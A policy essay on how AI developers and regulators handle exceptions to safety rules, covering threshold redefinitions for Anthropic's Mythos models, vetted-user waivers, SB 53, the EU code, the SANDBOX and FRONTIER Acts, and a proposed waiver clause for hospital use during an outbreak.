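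The judgment also depends on how Anthropic defines CB-2, which it changed on 26 May 2026. In 2025, the higher threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The new definition covers models that can substitute for scarce experts, which Anthropic said better matched the threat it was worried about. Two weeks later, it released Mythos 5. In the system card, Anthropic said it was "much less clear" that this model fell short of CB-2 than it had been for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is close enough to the 2025 wording that Mythos 5 might have crossed the older threshold.

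In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the expert-replacement scenario as a reasonable main concern but worries about looking only at that path. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change a threshold, or otherwise get around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. Mowshowitz thinks their release decisions have been good so far. By this argument, a company should be able to loosen its rules on good evidence, but the bar should be much higher when a release is pending, and the company should sometimes follow a rule it has come to think mistaken and accept the consequences.

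The change to CB-2 made less practical difference than it might have because Anthropic launched the public version of Mythos 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which was stricter than either threshold clearly required. Anthropic held its September judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. A company that is unsure of a classification can keep strict safeguards with only modest drawbacks, and the public should examine those safeguards at least as closely as the classification.

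Mowshowitz disagrees outright with another November decision, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns the actual pace of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed from ten units a year to five without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ten. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the model has not crossed the threshold because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might stay steady. This reasoning is coherent,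 but it means that METR's estimate and Anthropic's decision could both be correct. METR had objected in an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

### Telling a finding from a new definition

A company can leave a model outside a rule because it has found the model to be less dangerous, or because it has changed what the rule covers. These often happen together, and a press release may not distinguish them. Reviewers can tell them apart by applying the old and new definitions to the same model. If the model falls outside the rule under both, the exemption rests on the company's finding about the model. If it falls outside only under the new definition, the company needs to defend that definition as it would any other amendment.

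| Case | What the company relied on | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The release was experimental | A label, with no evidence about risk |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | It was less capable than a model already tested | A finding, explained late |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The clause also required long independent work, which the model had not shown | An interpretation and a finding |
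| Mythos 5, June 2026 | It could not replace scarce experts | A finding under a definition two weeks old |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The same | A finding under a definition five months old |

A definition's age is only a rough guide to whether it can be trusted, because new definitions can be better than old ones. Anthropic, for example, has revised its AI research threshold partly because readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. But a company that changes a definition shortly before a release probably knows which result it needs. It could remove much of the suspicion by publishing the result under both definitions.

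### Exceptions for vetted users

The most conventional exceptions in AI development are for users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, so access to it is a waiver.

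Safeguards that can't detect a user's intentions inevitably block some legitimate work. A security researcher looking for a flaw to fix asks much the same questions as a criminal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a weaker model answered requests to Fable 5 that touched on certain topics. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and the company offered trusted access to people doing security work. Without an option like this, biologists and security researchers would have good reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which is how rules that allow no exceptions usually fail.

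The companies themselves decide who is eligible for an exception. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed to judge applicants by their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. It said this vetting would compensate for the safeguards it would adjust. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government, and widened access later.

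Anthropic lifts safeguards for approved users only in some areas, so a hospital's security team does not automatically get fewer restrictions on biology. A model open to the public must withstand intensive attempts to defeat its safeguards, but since 2024 Anthropic's policy has said that for trusted users the company can rely on controlling who has access and monitoring what they do. Monitoring is needed because a vetted organisation can still employ a dishonest person or have its password stolen, and it works only if the company keeps records of use and someone examines them.

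A company can revoke a user's access in minutes while the model stays on its own servers, whereas the Food and Drug Administration took years to remove Makena from sale. But the company can't take back what the user has already learned, so quick detection matters more than the power to revoke. Applicants, like patients who seek unapproved drugs, may also drop out before anyone counts them, so an approval rate alone would not show whether the vetting was strict.

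Richard Epstein's complaint about waivers also applies to these programmes. A large hospital or bank can easily show that it is trustworthy, but an independent researcher may struggle to. Researchers who need a company's permission to study its most capable model also have a reason to be careful about criticising that company. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to someone outside the sales and product teams would reduce that dependence.

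### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

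This rule mostly requires developers to explain their changes, and a developer may weaken its framework as much as it likes if it gives a reason. The 30 days also start when the change is made, so a company could loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and justify the change nearly a month later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on timing because it requires the new text to be public by the day it takes effect. A company takes a greater risk if it departs from its framework without amending it, because the law requires it to follow the published text.

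New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law on framework changes. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must record how and why they changed their safety framework, with a version number and date, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary. Signatories must also reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think they are not following it. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models.

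In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any action over the allegation, and no penalty under the EU code is publicly known. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because the California law is less than a year old, the Commission's power to fine is four months old, and investigations are often confidential. Ambiguous clauses also make violations harder to prove, which gives companies little incentive to write clearly.

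The law may not apply to the document that the public knows best. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the legal requirements in California and Europe. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation can be sensible, since a company may be more willing to promise ambitious safeguards if missing a goal does not break the law. But it also lets a company move a commitment from the enforceable document to the voluntary one. A regulator who wants to count departures from safety frameworks should first check which promises each company has made legally enforceable.

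## What would a sound exception clause for an AI safety requirement contain?

Suppose a law forbids developers from deploying a powerful AI model until an independent evaluator has finished testing it. One developer's new model needs eight more weeks of tests, but a respiratory disease is spreading, and a network of 12 hospitals wants the model now to help doctors read scans and decide who needs intensive care first. The developer asks for a waiver. Refusing it could lead to deaths, but so could a dangerous fault that the evaluator has not yet found.

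No US federal law contains such a rule, though Congress is considering proposals. In September 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The federal tests of models' hacking abilities are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). State laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

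The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, is fairly close to the hypothetical rule. It would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier to assess their safeguards continuously, but developers would still decide whether to release a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no power to waive the verification duty.

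### The clause

| Part | What the clause provides | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It postpones the finished evaluation for one model version, one hospital network and one use. All other duties remain | Formosa Plastics asked for relief from record-keeping as well as pollution controls |
| Grounds | Waiting would probably cost lives, and no model that has passed evaluation can do the job | Methyl bromide users had to show that they had no feasible alternative |
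| Evidence | The developer submits a safety case, and the evaluator submits its results so far | The EPA's engineers did not check companies' emailed claims about air pollution |
| Decider | The regulator's engineers judge the evidence and the health department judges the need. Both must agree | Federal chief AI officers promote AI and also grant waivers |
| Compensating measures | Named clinicians use the model on the developer's servers, and doctors make every decision. The developer keeps logs and reports serious incidents within 24 hours. Half the hospitals start two weeks later, for comparison | After years of exemptions for a peanut pesticide, analysts had no recent untreated crops to study |
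| Term | Eight weeks, or less if the evaluation finishes or the model changes | Makena stayed on sale while its trial ran five years late |
| Silence | An unanswered application fails. An unrenewed waiver ends at once for new patients and after two weeks for existing ones | The EPA missed its deadline in 190 of 214 refinery decisions |
| Recertification | One extension of up to four weeks, on fresh evidence, and only if the evaluator caused the delay | The EPA left a rice pesticide application undecided for nearly five years |
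| Publication | The regulator publishes the decision, reasons and conditions within seven days | The EPA names exempt refineries but hides the scores that explain the results |
| Conversion | Three similar waivers for unrelated developers in one year trigger a review of the rule | The EPA questions a "special local need" once 15 states share it |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Here the main claim might be that eight weeks of supervised use will not seriously raise the risk to patients or anyone else. That depends on smaller claims: doctors notice the model's mistakes, outsiders cannot get into the system, and the model gives no serious help with weapons. The developer might support the first claim with a trial in which doctors reviewed old scans, some with deliberately wrong suggestions. Breaking up the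 argument lets the regulator see which claims lack evidence. But an applicant can write a tidy argument that leaves out a danger, so the evaluator should also give the regulator a list of the tests it has not run.

The main American proposal for AI waivers is Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, whose full text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025). Cruz told a hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Some of the bill's provisions support this. Consumers would keep their right to sue for damages, companies would have to report harm within 72 hours, and yearly reports to Congress would count the consumers affected. The hospital clause allows only 24 hours for reporting because a faulty model could misjudge hundreds of patients in three days.

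Other parts of the bill would make waivers hard to refuse or end. If an agency did not answer within 90 days, or 120 with an extension, the White House science office would presume that the agency had no objection. Many of the refinery exemptions could have been granted by default under such a rule. The office's director could overrule an agency's refusal even when the application was the director's own. The director "shall grant" each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement, so the company would not have to prove again that it needs the waiver.

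The bill's process for changing rules also favors amending or repealing them. Each year the director would send Congress a list of the rules that agencies had waived or refused to waive, with an explanation of why each "should be amended or repealed". The director would have no option to report that a rule was right. Under the hospital clause, the review could lead either to making emergency medical access a standing part of the rule or to stopping further waivers.

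The SANDBOX Act would let a company keep a waiver from a safety rule for ten years. The FRONTIER Act would set much stricter limits on government orders to suspend a dangerous model. A provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government could renew a final order only on a new finding. The hospital clause applies this stricter standard to the waiver.

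### When the hospitals become evaluators

The developer may be able to avoid the waiver procedure. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. If the hypothetical law used that definition, the developer could call the hospitals its evaluation partners and start immediately. That description might be accurate if 20 doctors were comparing the model's readings of old scans with their own, but not if 12 hospitals were using the model to decide who gets a bed.

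Models can also fall outside the rule without anyone deciding to exempt them. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models below the threshold.

A regulator can watch for both problems by keeping one public register of waivers and classification exits (decisions that a case falls outside the rule). Developers would register every planned deployment of a general-purpose model above a low size limit, including those they consider exempt. Each model would always keep the same number so that readers could follow it between categories. Outside reviewers would run a blind audit of randomly chosen exits every year.

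The European Union's database of AI systems has part of this design. It lists high-risk systems alongside systems that companies have removed from that category, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires a company to state which legal condition it relied on for the removal. The original version, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, also required a short summary of the grounds. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted the summary, although it called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Readers will learn that a company considers its hiring tool a narrow procedural aid, but they won't see its reasons. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment. The required entries have no field for emergency authorisations under Article 46, so readers cannot use the database to calculate the combined number of waivers and removals from the high-risk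 category.

### Reading the register

The table shows three years of entries in an imaginary register. Reviewers checked 20 exits each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deployments registered | 120 | 150 | 180 |
| Classified as covered | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| – evaluated before deployment | 88 | 90 | 79 |
| – deployed under a waiver | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| – deployed in breach of the rule | 2 | 1 | 0 |
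| Classified as outside the rule | 20 | 55 | 100 |
| – because access was for "evaluation" | 5 | 32 | 74 |
| Wrong exits among the 20 checked | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Evaluators tested 73 percent of all registered deployments in the first year and only 44 percent in the third. The decline doesn't show in the covered cases, where waivers fell from ten to one and the share of models that evaluators tested in time rose from 88 to 99 percent. But exits grew from 17 to 56 percent of registered deployments, mostly because developers described more access as evaluation.

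In the third year, the reviewers found nine mistakes in their sample of 20 exits. If developers had simply been running more genuine trials, that number should have stayed at about one. If the sample was typical, about 45 of that year's 100 exits belonged under the rule. Adding these to the 80 covered cases gives 125, of which 46 escaped evaluation through a wrong exit or a waiver. That is 37 percent, compared with 11 percent in the first year. The sample is small, and the true number of wrong exits could be anywhere from about 25 to 65. But even 25 would put the share at about a quarter, more than double the first year's.

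A change in the law can also reduce the number of covered cases at once. Regulation 2026/1744, for example, took AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk requirements and left it to machinery law. For at least a year after such a change, the register should give counts under both the old and new definitions. The register will still miss models that developers never register, so the regulator should compare it with product announcements and with what hospitals and other large customers say they use.

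### Where the comparison with drugs and pollution weakens

AI models change much faster than FDA-approved drugs, which stay chemically the same, or paper mills, which stay in one place. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and two newer versions by November. A two-year waiver granted for Mythos 5 at its release would still have had 19 months left in November, and the company might have claimed that it covered the new models too. The SANDBOX Act attaches a waiver to a product or service and does not expressly require a new application when the company replaces the underlying model.

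A waiver should therefore end when the developer replaces the model, even before the waiver's expiry date. Updates are harder to handle, because a waiver that ended with every security fix would discourage developers from making fixes. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" is a starting point. It covers significant changes that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as adding a feature or allowing users to fine-tune the model. In the hospital case, the developer could fix a security flaw at once if it told the regulator the same day and repeated a set list of tests. Retraining the model, giving it new tools or opening it to new users would end the waiver. The regulator should compare each update with the version in the original application, because twenty small changes can together produce a very different model.

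A waiver for an AI model can also harm people further away. Patients who take an unapproved drug bear most of the risk and have agreed to it, and toxic air mainly affects people near the plant. But if a criminal steals a doctor's password and uses the model to attack a power grid, the victims may live in another country and gain nothing from the waiver. The regulator therefore has to weigh the risks to outsiders as well as the risks and benefits to the hospitals' patients. The developer should keep its safeguards against weapons and hacking on. They will sometimes block a doctor's legitimate question about a virus, but doctors rarely need instructions for growing or altering a virus to treat patients.

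Few organisations can check a safety case for an advanced model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a federal proposal relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to build. Governments can also keep evaluators away from models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models, but reversed that decision in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

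If evaluators are scarce, every developer will have the same excuse for missing the deadline. If the regulator accepts it, waivers will become routine before the rule has ever worked. The regulator would do better to openly postpone the less important tests for everyone and keep the tests for the worst dangers in force. When technical standards and national authorities were late, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028 for all companies. This treated companies equally, but it also delayed the protection.

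### Requirements that should allow no waiver

A time limit on a waiver is useless if the harm cannot be undone. Published weights cannot be recalled, so no waiver should let a developer publish a model's weights before the evaluation is complete. Nor should a waiver exempt a developer from the basic security that protects a dangerous model's weights, since a thief could publish them. A developer could still ask for a variance if it protected the weights at least as well in a different way.

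Every waiver should also require logging, incident reports and entry in the register, because without them the regulator cannot tell whether the waiver's other conditions are working. It should also require that the developer be able to cut off access.

These duties meet the earlier test for a workable absolute rule, since developers and users can nearly always do without what they forbid. The hospitals can use the model over the internet without holding its weights. A hospital with no reliable connection would have to use an older model that has passed evaluation, and some of its patients might do worse as a result. Legislators should review the list every few years so that its duties do not outlast the reasons for them, as the ban on carcinogenic colours did.

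### Cost, capture, secrecy and delay

A safety case, like other demanding kinds of proof, favours applicants that can afford specialists. Concern for start-ups is prominent among the endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, where the chip designer Arm also praises the SANDBOX Act's "transparent waiver process". A rule can address this concern by excluding small developers. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty, for example, applies only to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. But size is a poor guide to danger, because a small company can adapt a powerful model whose weights are already public.

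Reducing the paperwork is safer than reducing the proof required. The European Union is preparing a simplified documentation form for smaller companies, and the SANDBOX Act would let officials help applicants complete their forms. A regulator could also publish an example safety case for others to adapt. Small developers would still pay more in proportion to their income, and the hospital clause does not solve that.

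Officials who depend on companies for expertise may also come to favour them. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a risky model justify the danger, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. The hospital clause gives that decision to two public bodies that must both agree, so an applicant would have to win over both. The random audit would make favouritism easier to detect. The regulator could also reduce developers' influence over evaluators by assigning evaluators from a licensed list. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own verifier, though the verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry.

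Even a sound exception clause won't help if companies weaken the rule before it becomes law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the company's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

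National security can be a good reason to hide a waiver's details, but outsiders will find that justification hard to challenge. The register should count secret waivers, as federal agencies already must, and secret exits too. Reviewers with security clearance should include both in the random sample. Each claim of secrecy should expire unless an official renews it with reasons. These measures would not have stopped the Gulf drilling exemption, because the law made the Defense Secretary's finding decisive. If legislators give one official that power, a register can only show how often the official uses it.

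Finally, the procedure could be too slow for an outbreak. The EU AI Act's *Article 46* lets some users deploy a system in an emergency before requesting authorisation, but not companies or hospitals. The hospital clause could let a duty officer at the regulator grant ten days' access within 24 hours, once the health department had confirmed the emergency. This provisional waiver would lapse unless the full decision followed. If the regulator then refused, doctors should mark and recheck whatever the model had produced, because discarding it, as Article 46 requires, could leave gaps in patients' records. Some patients might still die during the first day's wait. Letting the developer start without confirmation would avoid that delay, but any developer could then avoid the evaluation by claiming an emergency.
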